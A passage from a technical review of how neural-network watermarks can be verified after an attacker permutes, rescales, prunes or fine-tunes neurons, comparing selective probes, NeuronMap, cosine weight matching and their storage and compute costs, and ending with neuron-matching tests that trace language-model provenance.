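2. For each original row y that is still unassigned, calculate the factor β = (r·y)/(y·y) that brings y closest to r.
3. Assign the neuron to the row with the smallest remaining distance, and record β as its scale.
4. Repeat for the next neuron until every neuron has a place, then undo the estimated order and scales and read the watermark.

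The squared distance in step 3 equals ‖r‖²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between r and y. If the responses are non-negative, the search therefore picks the original neuron with the highest cosine similarity. This is the same comparison of proportions as in the table above. Selective probes could serve as the inputs just as well.

The greedy search handles silent neurons poorly. If r is all zeros, β and the distance are both zero for every original row, so the search assigns the neuron to the last unassigned row. That may leave another neuron without its correct row. A one-to-one assignment over the whole layer would reduce this risk.

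Adding, removing or merging units breaks the one-to-one matching that all these methods assume. NeuronMap fills in zeros for missing neurons and discards surplus ones. Li and colleagues claim, but did not test, that added neurons are unlikely to disrupt its matching.

#### Which inputs worked best

Li and colleagues compared training samples, random inputs and optimised triggers, using 10, 20, 50 or 100 of each. More inputs generally gave better results. After fine-tuning, the optimised triggers did worse than the other two kinds, and neurons' responses to them drifted further. Li and colleagues attribute this to the triggers' design, which pushes neurons to very high or very low responses. They recommend using a large set of random inputs, which take almost no work to produce.

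This is the closest published measurement to a test of selective probes under fine-tuning, and it isn't encouraging, since selective probes are also optimised for extreme responses. But the triggers had a problem that selective probes don't. Each trigger encodes one digit of every neuron's number. With two response levels, a layer of 256 neurons needs only eight digits, and according to the published formula every later digit is the same for all neurons. In a set of 100 triggers, 92 would then be optimised to make the whole layer respond alike. This can't fully explain the result, because the optimised triggers also did worse in sets of ten, where most of the digits are useful. Selective probes are optimised for a different goal, and their drift matters only relative to their margin, which Li and colleagues didn't measure.

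#### Results and running time

Li and colleagues tested five verification schemes on six networks, from LeNet, a small digit classifier, to the language model RoBERTa-Large. The layers tested had 16 to 3,072 neurons. For each type of network, they trained 20 watermarked copies and 20 unrelated ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a scheme finds a better match in a randomly chosen watermarked copy than in an unrelated network. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

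| Attack on both marked layers | AUC without NeuronMap | AUC with NeuronMap |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | 0.00–0.59 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning, then permutation and rescaling | 0.00–0.57 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning, then permutation and rescaling | 0.00–0.55 | 0.94–1.00 |

The values close to zero come from one scheme that measures distances between responses. Rescaling can make these distances larger than those of an unrelated network. The results with NeuronMap in the last two rows almost equal those for networks that were fine-tuned or pruned but never reordered, so most of the remaining loss came from damage to the watermark itself.

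The AUC can be 1.00 even if NeuronMap misplaces some neurons, as long as watermarked copies still score better than unrelated ones. Li and colleagues don't report Ψ for these tests, but they do give the error rate of Uchida's watermark in ResNet-34. It rose by 3.7 percentage points after fine-tuning alone, and by 4.0 after fine-tuning followed by reordering and NeuronMap.

Li and colleagues report NeuronMap's running times only as graphs. They describe it as fast compared with training and watermarking, and say that computing the optimised triggers usually took longer than the matching. A watermark stored in the weights roughly doubles the time, because the preceding layer must be mapped too. The attack took between 2.4 seconds and 1 minute 43 seconds, depending on the network.

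Matching can also make unrelated networks look alike, because it fits the suspect network to the owner's as closely as possible. In one layer of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input), Li and colleagues could no longer tell related from unrelated weights once pruning exceeded 60 percent. Selective probes can mislead in a similar way, because some neuron always responds most strongly, even in an unrelated network. An owner should first run the probes on unrelated networks to see what results occur by chance.

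### Do neurons keep their function?

Identifying a neuron by its responses only makes sense if fine-tuning leaves those responses recognisable. DeepJudge-2, one of the five verification schemes in the NeuronMap experiments, measures this. It records which neurons are active for each of 100 optimised inputs, and later counts the neuron-input pairs in which that activity has changed. The table shows the increase Li and colleagues found in this count, assuming they divide it by the total number of pairs. Their notation leaves this slightly unclear.

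| Network | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Autoencoder | 5.8% | 12% |
| ResNet-34 | 13% | 14% |
| Transformer language model | 16% | 18% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 24% |

On this reading, most neurons kept most of their behaviour. Of the two language models, RoBERTa-Large changed less than a third as much as the smaller Transformer. The figures are averages over two layers, so a few neurons may have changed completely without much effect on them. They also count only threshold crossings, so they can miss a drop in response when a probe initially excites its target well above the threshold.

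A more recent experiment had a similar result. Riaño and colleagues marked a spiking language model in 2026, and all 20 keys still passed after fine-tuning, so the neurons listed in those keys must have kept much of their original behaviour. Neither experiment shows how neurons behave after the long, varied fine-tuning that turns a general language model into a commercial assistant.

### Stored probes and new searches

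An owner who receives a changed network could search for a new probe for each neuron and compare these with the originals. This is usually a worse test than feeding in the stored probes, because searches through several layers can end at different inputs even in an unchanged network, as the widely varying runs of Thompson and colleagues showed. Layer-input probes are less affected, since the best probe under a length limit is unique when the margin is positive.

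An attacker can also mislead a new search. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which activation maximisation produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to what a unit responds to in natural images. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar effect without changing the architecture. They retrained the network so that a search starting from typical noise moves towards an image of the attacker's choice, while performance on normal data stays much the same.

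Stored probes aren't recomputed using the altered network's gradients, so this manipulation can't change them. It can still change the response to a stored probe, especially one that resembles the unnatural images the attack targets. An attacker who knows the probe can change the response to it directly. Suppose the layer with A, B and C normally receives only inputs along (1, 1), and the attacker adds (2, −2) to B, making it (3, 0). B's response to (1, 1) is still 3, so the network behaves as before on normal inputs. But A's probe (1.58, −1.58) now produces 4.74 in B and 3.16 in A, so the owner picks the wrong neuron.

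The attack works because A's probe is perpendicular to the ordinary inputs, which also protected it from fine-tuning. Although probes like this are the safest against accidental change, they are also the easiest to sabotage, so the owner has to keep them secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that someone who knows NeuronMap's inputs could suppress the responses to them. They consider the threat limited because the attack they describe requires modifying the architecture.

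### Inputs that are meant to react to small changes

He, Zhang and Lee (2019) pursue the opposite goal in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*. To detect whether anyone has tampered with a network running on someone else's server, they search for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change slightly. They do this by maximising the size of the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. The owner records the correct outputs and later checks whether the server still returns them.

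In the three-neuron layer, the input (1, 0.01) is useful for detecting weight changes but is a poor probe, because two neurons respond to it almost equally. Neuron 3 responds with 1.01 and neuron 1 with 1, so raising neuron 1's first weight by 0.02 makes neuron 1 respond most. By the earlier worst-case bound, neuron 3 is certain to stay strongest only for weight changes below about 0.005, compared with 0.354 for the probe (1, 1).

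Sensitive samples don't require white-box access, and permuting neurons doesn't affect them if the network's outputs stay the same. The owner can use them to detect that the weights have changed, but not to identify individual neurons.

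## What a probe for every neuron costs in storage and compute

De Sousa Trias and colleagues gave up on selective probes because, they say, storing one input per neuron takes a lot of memory and running them all takes considerable computation. They describe the set of inputs as "bigger than the model itself". They give a formula for the storage but no figures. The totals and ratios below are calculated from published layer sizes unless a source is named.

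### Storage for one layer

In a convolutional layer, a layer-input probe holds one map for every neuron in the previous layer. De Sousa Trias and colleagues give the storage cost as

O(Nₗ₋₁ · Nₗ · Mₗ₋₁),

where Nₗ₋₁ is the number of neurons in the previous layer, Nₗ the number in the layer under test and Mₗ₋₁ the number of positions in each incoming map. The O means that the cost grows in proportion to this product, which is also the number of values in a full set of probes.

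A layer with K × K filters has Nₗ₋₁ · Nₗ · K² weights. Dividing the first product by the second gives

probe values / weights = M / K².

The numbers of neurons cancel, so the ratio of probe values to weights depends only on the size of the maps relative to the filters. In a fully connected layer, M and K are both 1, so the probes hold exactly as many values as the weights. A layer of 1 × 1 filters on 56 × 56 maps is a bad case, with 3,136 probe values for every weight.

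De Sousa Trias and colleagues used the first convolution in the fourth block of VGG-16 as their example. It has 256 input channels, 512 neurons and 3 × 3 filters, which makes 1.18 million weights. For the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, each incoming map has 4 × 4 positions (*Towards Generalized Entropic Sparsification for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2024), so the probes hold 256 × 512 × 16 = 2.10 million values, 1.8 times the number of weights. For the 224 × 224 images that VGG-16 was built for, each map has 28 × 28 positions (*Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding*, 2024), so the probes hold 102.8 million values, 87 times the number of weights.

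| Block of VGG-16 | Input maps for 32 × 32 images | Probe values per weight | Input maps for 224 × 224 images | Probe values per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 114 | 224 × 224 | 5,575 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 28 | 112 × 112 | 1,394 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 7.1 | 56 × 56 | 348 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 1.8 | 28 × 28 | 87 |
| 5 | 2 × 2 | 0.44 | 14 × 14 | 22 |

### Are the probes bigger than the model?

The probes for the example layer alone contain 2.10 million values, about 14 percent of the 14.7 million weights that *DCT-Conv* (2020) reports for the convolutional layers of VGG-16. For the large-image version, they contain 102.8 million values, 74 percent of the 138 million parameters that *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports.

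But an owner usually needs probes for more than one layer, because layer-input probes work only if the previous layer is in its original order, and an attacker can shuffle every layer. On CIFAR-10, the owner needs probes for the example layer and the seven convolutional layers before it, a total of 23.3 million values. Probes for all 13 convolutional layers hold 34.8 million values, or 2.4 times the number of convolutional weights. For 224 × 224 images the total is 1.7 billion, 12 times the size of the entire network. At 32 bits per value, that is 6.8 GB of probes for a network of about 0.55 GB. The claim is therefore right for a whole network, provided the owner stores complete maps.

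An owner who reads a neuron's response at a single position can crop the probe to a 3 × 3 patch of each incoming map, because a 3 × 3 filter uses only that patch to compute the response. In the example layer, each cropped probe has 256 × 9 = 2,304 values, as many as the neuron has weights. With this cropping, the ratio of probe values to weights is 1 in every convolutional layer, whatever the image size, and the probes for all 13 layers hold 14.7 million values.

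Cropping also makes the search easier, because a full-map probe has to keep the other neurons quiet at every position and a cropped probe at only one. De Sousa Trias and colleagues don't discuss cropping, which removes most of their objection about storage, although the probes still take up as much space as a second copy of the convolutional weights.

### Probes stored as images

A probe fed to the network's input is the size of an image, however deep the neuron is. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional neurons, and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so storing one probe per neuron for CIFAR-10 takes 13.0 million values, slightly fewer than the network's 14.7 million convolutional weights. For 224 × 224 images, the probes take 636 million values, 4.6 times the number of parameters in the entire network.

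These probes can be cropped too, though by less. A neuron in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the example layer on 60 × 60 and one in the last convolutional layer on 196 × 196. If the owner stores only these patches and pastes each into a blank image for the test, the number of stored values falls from 636 million to 157 million. At 8 bits per value, as in an ordinary image file, the cropped set would take up 157 MB, compared with 553 MB for the network with its 32-bit weights.

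### Computing the probes and running them

The work of creating a set of probes is

neurons × starts × steps × (forward pass + backward pass).

The forward pass computes the responses, and the backward pass uses about as much compute to find the gradient with respect to the input. With 700 steps, the number Bashivan and colleagues used for their images, and one start per neuron, full-map probes for the example layer on CIFAR-10 require about 1.4 × 10¹³ multiplications. Training the network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, so the probes add 0.6 percent to the training compute. Cropping reduces the compute for the probes by a factor of 16, since the filters are then applied at one position instead of 16. The number of steps is the least certain part of the estimate, because Burg and colleagues ran searches of between ten and 10,000 steps.

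Network-input probes take much more compute, because every step runs through all the earlier layers. For all 4,224 neurons, the same 700 steps come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or 60 percent of the number used in training. Two starts per neuron would take more compute than training did. An owner who also optimises each probe over six altered copies of the network, as Li and colleagues did with their triggers, multiplies the work by seven and has to make the copies first. As Li and colleagues point out for triggers, computing probes leaves the network unchanged, so many machines can share the work.

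The compute needed for probes can be compared with what watermarking itself adds to training. MPAI, a standards organisation for AI-based data coding, measured this for two methods. Embedding a mark with a training term like Uchida's lengthened training by 16.67 percent on average. A black-box method, which trains the network to give prearranged wrong answers to a set of secret images, lengthened it by 62.69 percent. Layer-input probes for one layer add little to either, while network-input probes for every layer could take as much extra compute as the black-box method.

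Each probe takes a single forward pass. The total work is small, although De Sousa Trias and colleagues count this batch of Nₗ inputs as part of the method's drawback. Running all 512 full-map probes through the example layer takes about as many multiplications as classifying 31 ordinary images, at either image size. Running the network-input probes for every layer takes about as much work as classifying 3,100 images, fewer than a third of CIFAR-10's test set. The full-map batch for large images would occupy 411 MB at 32 bits per value, but the owner doesn't have to load it all at once.

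### What shared triggers cost

The published storage comparison, in the *Hitchhiker's guide* by De Sousa Trias and colleagues, uses the third layer of ResNet-18, which has 64 × 128 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 weights. The 160 shared triggers of 32 × 32 pixels hold 163,840 values, so the owner must keep secret 2.2 times as much information as the triggers protect.

This calculation counts one colour channel. Counting all three channels of the CIFAR-10 images raises the total for the triggers to 491,520 values, or 6.7 times the number of weights in the layer. One network-input probe for each of the layer's 128 neurons would take 393,216 values, and cropped layer-input probes would take 73,728. But any set of images looks large compared with one small layer near the input. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights in all, and the number of values in the colour triggers is less than 5 percent of that.

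Triggers save more in wider layers. The rows of a 256 × 256 Hadamard matrix and their negatives provide 512 codes, any two of which differ in at least half their entries. That is enough codes for the example layer of VGG-16, so the owner would need 256 triggers instead of 512 probes. If both are cropped to one position, the triggers hold 0.59 million values and the probes 1.18 million.

### A language model

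Language models have far more neurons, but they have no maps to multiply the storage. Each layer of a model like Llama contains a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 layers, with 14,336 neurons in each MLP and 4,096 values in each MLP's input. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the same sizes for Llama 3.1 8B and a total of 8.03 billion parameters. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons in total. A probe fed directly into an MLP has 4,096 values, so storing one for every neuron takes 1.88 billion values, or 3.8 GB at 16 bits per value. The model itself takes 16 GB at the same precision.

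A probe here is only half the size of the neuron's incoming weights. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows that the MLP has two incoming weight matrices, so each neuron has two lists of 4,096 weights. The neuron computes a weighted sum with each list, passes one sum through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Suppose the two lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) produces a response of zero because the second sum is zero, while (1, 1) produces 0.73. A probe has to make both sums large, so the tolerance bounds for plain ReLU layers don't apply directly.

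Text probes take up much less space. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a 20-token text fits in 43 bytes.

| Model | MLP neurons | Layer-input probes at 16 bits | Share of the model's size | 20-token text probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 3.8 GB | 23% | 19 MB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.29 million | 38 GB | 27% | 97 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.71 million | 220 GB | 27% | 285 MB |

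Prompts take less storage than layer-input probes but far more computation to find. At the 200 seconds that Thompson and colleagues needed for each 12-token prompt in Pythia-12B, one search for every neuron in the 8B model would take 2.9 years on one graphics card. Layer-input probes require only the layer's own weights and ordinary gradient ascent. With 700 steps each, the whole set takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or 25 minutes on a card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Most owners will therefore find it cheaper to store 3.8 GB of layer-input probes than to search for prompts.

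### Ways to reduce the cost

Storing probes at lower precision saves space. Rounding a probe changes the responses slightly, but an owner can measure the change by running the rounded probes on the original network before relying on them. In a layer with random weights, the probes can be very coarse. Suppose such a layer has 512 neurons with 2,304 weights each, and the owner builds each probe from only the signs of a neuron's weights, so that every entry is 1 or −1. The target neuron's response is still about 80 percent of the largest possible for an input of that length, while the strongest response from any other neuron is about 6 percent. At one bit per entry, the layer's probes take up 147 kB, compared with 4.7 MB for its weights at 32 bits.

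Probes for similar neurons can be rounded less before they fail. In the layer with A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and C = (−1, 1), C's best probe is (−2, 1). Keeping only the signs gives (−1, 1), to which C responds with 2 and B with 1. The rounded probe still identifies C, but its margin relative to its length falls from 1.34 to 0.71.

An owner needs probes only for the neurons that matter to the watermark. One scheme in MPAI's standard records the positions of selected weights, 512 in most of the tests. Each weight connects two neurons, so at most 1,024 neurons are involved. In VGG-16, their probes would take less than a quarter of the space of a full set. This saving is available for network-input probes. With layer-input probes, the owner has to restore every earlier layer in full before the chosen probes can work. A language model like Llama is an exception, because all of its MLPs read from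 the same 4,096 channels. Once the owner has restored the order of those channels, they can test any selection of neurons in any layer.

*Shared inputs.* Triggers could save the most in very wide layers, but prescribed codes are also hardest to produce there. By Cover's formula, a plain ReLU layer with 14,336 neurons and 4,096 inputs can produce fewer than one in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the conceivable on/off patterns, so the owner would have to choose codes from the patterns the layer can produce.

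A simpler solution is to record responses instead of prescribing them. Li and colleagues recommend random inputs for NeuronMap. A computer can regenerate these from a short number called a seed, so the owner stores only the seed and the responses. For 100 inputs and the 512 neurons of the example layer, there are 51,200 responses, about 4 percent of the number of weights in the layer.

An owner who keeps the original network doesn't have to store any probes, because they can rerun the search when probes are needed, though this takes compute. But this owner also has the original weights and could compare them directly with those of the suspect network, without any probes.

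### When the verifier does not have the original weights

Stored probes are useful mainly to someone who has to identify neurons without the original network. The literature disagrees on how common this situation is. The *Hitchhiker's guide* assumes that the unaltered model is already public, so anyone can use its weights for comparison. In Li and colleagues' 2023 procedure, a judge examines the suspect network, and the owner submits only a secret key and a program that checks for the watermark. They say that the owner need not send the network to the judge. The key could include probes or NeuronMap's recorded responses, which take up less space than probes.

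In either case, the owner has to fix the evidence in advance. Li and colleagues have the owner register a digital signature of the key and the program with the judge or on a distributed ledger, which establishes when they existed. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant can inspect the network and choose a key to fit it, as Riaño and colleagues show with a spiking network that carried no watermark. A random key matched 13 of 32 bits in the network's internal states, but all 32 matched when the claimant chose which neurons to read and which bits to expect.

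Probes allow the same kind of fraud. Anyone with white-box access can compute good selective probes for someone else's network, so working probes don't prove ownership. The claimant could even choose the "original" order to suit a false watermark. In the earlier example with Uchida's scheme, two entries of 0.5 and −0.2 give a 1 in one order and a 0 in the other, so a claimant who chooses the order afterwards can choose the bit.

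The registered record can be a 32-byte cryptographic hash, however large the set of probes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the data changes, so the owner must keep the probes exactly as they were. This is a reason to store them even if the owner still has the original network, because recomputing them on different hardware may change the last digits, and the hash would no longer match.

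Submitting probes instead of weights can still reveal the weights. If a layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, the exact-zero probes are the columns of the pseudo-inverse W⁺, and the pseudo-inverse of W⁺ is W, so anyone who receives the full set can calculate the layer's weights. Probes that resemble the neurons' own weight vectors reveal much of the same information. This matters little if the suspect network is a copy, because the judge has already seen nearly the same weights, but if it is unrelated, the owner has disclosed a layer unnecessarily. Network-input probes carry less risk, because the image passes through all the earlier layers before it reaches the neuron and doesn't directly reveal the weights of any one of them.

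## Matching neurons by their weights or by ordinary data

An owner who still has the original network, or can download it, can compare its weights directly with those of the altered copy. De Sousa Trias and colleagues ruled out a simpler method that needs only one number per neuron, then chose weight comparison over selective probes.

### Ranking neurons by the size of their weights

The simpler method sorts neurons by their L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights. The owner records the original order and later sorts the altered copy the same way. In the layer with A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and C = (−1, 1), B has a norm of 3, but A and C both have a norm of 2, so the owner can't use the ranking to distinguish A from C, even though their weight vectors point in opposite directions.

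Two neurons in a trained network rarely have exactly the same norm, but near-ties are common. In the 512-neuron layer of VGG-16 that De Sousa Trias and colleagues use as their example, the smallest gap between two norms is around 10⁻⁵. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. If 512 norms fall at random in an interval 10 wide, the smallest gap is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁵, although the average is 0.02. When De Sousa Trias and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer bits, the ranking broke down before the classifier lost any accuracy.

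Some networks also scale every neuron to the same norm, so neurons cannot be ranked by norm. In a ReLU network, an attacker can produce any ranking by rescaling neurons and compensating in the next layer.

### Comparing the direction of the weights

The method that De Sousa Trias and colleagues settled on compares whole weight vectors by cosine similarity:

1. Take the first layer of the original network and the first layer of the altered one.
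2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every original weight vector and every altered one.
3. Match each original neuron with the altered neuron most similar to it.
4. Move the altered neurons back to their original places, and reorder the next layer's input weights to match.
5. Go on to the next layer, and stop before the output layer.

As with layer-input probes, the owner has to restore each layer before moving on to the next.

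Suppose someone shuffles A, B and C and slightly changes their weights. The layer's weights are then (1.1, 1.8), (−0.9, 1.2) and (0.8, −1.1), in that order.

| Original neuron | Place 1: (1.1, 1.8) | Place 2: (−0.9, 1.2) | Place 3: (0.8, −1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, −1) | −0.23 | −0.99 | **0.99** |
| B = (1, 2) | **1.00** | 0.45 | −0.46 |
| C = (−1, 1) | 0.23 | **0.99** | −0.99 |

The largest entry in each row gives the answer: A is in place 3, B in place 1 and C in place 2.

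### Results on nine networks

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested the method on nine architectures and five datasets, covering image classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection and video compression. In each network they shuffled the penultimate layer and applied one of the four other changes. The table gives the re-synchronisation success rate Ψ. The CIFAR-10 rows are averages over ten training runs.

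| Network | Dataset | 10% more training | Noise, Ω = 5 | Noise, Ω = 10 | 2 bits per weight | 99% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 94.9 | 100 | 99.6 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 100 | 77.3 | 12.9 | 31.5 | 81.1 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 100 | 76.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 78.8 |
| ViT-b-32 | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 95.4 |
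| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 100 | 99.8 | 43.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| DeepLabV3 | Cityscapes | 100 | 92.2 | 12.9 | 100 | 90.2 |
| YOLO-v5n | COCO | 100 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 56.5 | 25.9 |
| DVC | UVG | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |

Fine-tuning displaced no neurons, but the test was mild because it resumed the original training for at most a tenth of its length. VGG-16's error went from 9.96 to 9.89 percent, so the weights probably changed very little. Adapting a network to a new task could change them much more.

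The poor results at 2 bits matter less than they seem to, because ResNet50 and ResNet101 both had an error of 99.9 percent at that precision, which would make them useless to an attacker. At 4 bits, every network except YOLO-v5n and DVC still had a Ψ of 100.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues conclude that, apart from YOLO, Ψ stays close to 100 when noise starts to raise the error. Their full results contain some less comfortable cases, in which the network still worked fairly well but the method misplaced many neurons:

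| Network and change | Ψ | Task error before | Task error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5n, 91% pruning | 65.9 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| ResNet101, 99% pruning | 78.8 | 22.6 | 26.0 |
| DeepLabV3, noise at Ω = 6 | 64.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepLabV3, noise at Ω = 10 | 12.9 | 32.3 | 39.7 |

For pruning, they point to the residual connections in the ResNets and YOLO. When they pruned the whole network instead of one layer, these architectures behaved like the others. They don't discuss DeepLabV3, where an attacker could hide most of the order with noise and keep a weaker but still usable segmentation network.

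The number of weights per neuron explains part of the difference between networks. Noise of strength Ω lowers the expected similarity between a neuron and its original to 1/√(1 + Ω²), which is 0.20 at Ω = 5 and 0.10 at Ω = 10. The similarity between two unrelated random vectors with d entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The last convolution of ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons with only 512 weights each, so the best of the 2,047 wrong matches typically reaches 0.15 by chance. For random weights, this predicts a Ψ of about 83 at Ω = 5 and 13 at Ω = 10. The measured values are 77.3 and 12.9, assuming this is the layer that was shuffled. For 512 neurons with 2,304 weights each, the same calculation gives a Ψ of about 95 at Ω = 10.

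These tests shuffled one layer, so they don't show how mistakes build up when an owner restores a network layer by layer. In the *Hitchhiker's guide*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues shuffled and restored every layer in four networks carrying three kinds of watermark. They report that the watermarks became robust to permutation.

### When two neurons have the same best match

Step 3 treats each original neuron separately, so two of them can end up with the same match. Suppose fine-tuning changes H from the earlier example from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) and leaves K at (3, 1).

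| | Altered H: (2, 1.5) | K: (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original H | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Original K | 0.949 | 1.000 |

Both original neurons are most similar to K, so the published algorithm would copy K into both places and lose the altered H. This would damage the network as well as the neurons' order.

Linear assignment prevents this by choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The correct pairing scores 0.984 + 1.000 = 1.984 and the swapped one 0.990 + 0.949 = 1.939, so the owner recovers the right order. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every order. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, but it is still quick for a layer of 512.

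A one-to-one assignment gives every neuron a partner, even when the right one no longer exists. The owner therefore still has to check the similarity scores, because a neuron whose best available match scores 0.05 may have been replaced.

### Cosine matching as a form of probing

Cosine matching looks like an alternative to probing, but it does the same calculation. The similarity between the original vector w and an altered vector w̃ⱼ is

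cos(w, w̃ⱼ) = (w̃ⱼ · w) / (‖w̃ⱼ‖ ‖w‖).

The product w̃ⱼ · w is the weighted sum that the altered neuron would compute if the owner fed w into the layer. The length ‖w‖ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The probe is therefore the neuron's original weight vector, and the owner divides each response, taken before ReLU, by the length of the responding neuron's weight vector. By the hull geometry described earlier, this division makes each neuron's own weight vector a probe that identifies it, unless another neuron's weight vector points in exactly the same direction.

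The division also counters the earlier sabotage, which changed B to (3, 0) and made it respond to A's probe with 4.74, while A responded with only 3.16. Dividing each response by the length of the neuron's weight vector, 3 for B and 1.41 for A, gives 1.58 for B and 2.24 for A, so A again has the stronger response.

An optimised probe can still separate similar neurons better. If H and K are scaled to length 1, H's own vector h gives it a margin of just 0.01 over K's vector k. An input of length 1 along the difference h − k gives a margin of 0.14. Linear assignment recovers this advantage without any search. For two neurons, the total for the correct pairing minus the total for the swapped pairing is

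h·h̃ + k·k̃ − h·k̃ − k·h̃ = (h − k)·(h̃ − k̃),

which is the gap between the two altered neurons' responses to the input h − k. This is why the assignment placed H correctly when its own best match was wrong.

The two methods also need about the same storage and computation once the owner crops the probes to a single position, because cropped probes are as large as the weights. In the 512-neuron layer of VGG-16, comparing all pairs of neurons takes about 6 × 10⁸ multiplications, and so does running the 512 cropped probes. Cosine matching avoids the search for probes, which at 700 steps per probe would take about 1,400 times as much work as the comparison. It also saves storage when the original network is public.

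### Changes that cosine similarity misses

Rescaling a neuron can change what a network does, as in the earlier case of the missed pedestrians, even though the neuron's cosine similarity to the original stays at exactly 1.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues calculate how much such a change affects the neuron. They assume that its weighted sum z follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that an attacker multiplies the weights by 1 + k. They measure the difference between the old sum and the new sum z̃ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

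D(z‖z̃) = log(1 + k) + (σ² + k²μ²) / (2(1 + k)²σ²) − 1/2.

With a mean of zero, the divergence is 0.009 when the weights grow by 10 percent, 0.32 when they double and 0.81 when they halve. (The version printed for responses after ReLU appears to have lost a factor of 1/4 in its last step. It comes out at twice the bell-curve value, although the same derivation treats that value as an upper limit.)

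The proposed length check catches this change. Direction and length fully determine a vector, so a neuron that matches exactly on both has its original incoming weights. Its bias could still differ, because the method is described for layers without biases. An inspector can also check the bias by adding it to the weight vector as one more entry.

### Matching by responses to ordinary data

Researchers were matching neurons by their responses years before the method was used to repair watermarks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues investigated whether networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features. They trained four versions of AlexNet on ImageNet and ran the validation images through all of them. For each pair of networks, they calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the same layer of the other. Correlation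 measures whether two neurons' activations rise and fall together, regardless of scale.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched each neuron to its most correlated partner in the other network, and also found the best one-to-one assignment. The two approaches agreed for most neurons. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons for what the other does with five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. In the first layer, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one.

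*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a stricter definition of a match and found almost no single neurons that learn similar representations in separately trained networks. This limits what neuron matching can reveal about unrelated networks, but it helps an owner recognise an altered copy of their network, because the copy inherits its neurons from the original while an unrelated network should have few convincing matches.

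*Git Re-Basin* (2022) uses matching to merge two separately trained networks. Averaging their weights directly would combine unrelated neurons, so the method first reorders the neurons in one network to resemble the other. One version compares the neurons' responses and solves a linear assignment problem for each layer. As with network-input probes, the order of neurons in earlier layers doesn't affect the result, so an owner can restore a single marked layer without changing the ones before it.

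Another version compares weights and, as *Model Merging* (2026) points out, needs no data. But each weight matrix depends on the neuron order in both its own layer and the one before it. According to *PLeaS* (2024), the resulting problem is a sum of linked assignments that Git Re-Basin solves greedily. An owner comparing a simple chain of layers with its original can avoid this difficulty by starting at the input, where the order is known.

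Ordinary data may fail to distinguish two different neurons, as with F and G at the start, and it shows only what a neuron does on that kind of data. But in the NeuronMap experiments, ordinary and even random inputs were enough when the only task was to undo a permutation.

### Tracing where a language model came from

Developers of language models have a related problem, because anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and publish the result as their own. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses neuron matching to test whether two models were trained independently.

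The basic test calculates the cosine similarities between the neurons of two MLPs, using either weights or responses, then solves the linear assignment problem to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If the models were trained independently, this matching is in random order. Fine-tuning leaves neurons in place, so each neuron in a model tends to match the neuron with the same number in its fine-tuned copy. The test measures how closely the matching follows the original order and converts this into a p-value, the probability of at least as much agreement between independent models.

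Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small to represent in the usual number format. One of the models was Llemma, which its developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of the tokens in Llama 2's original training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

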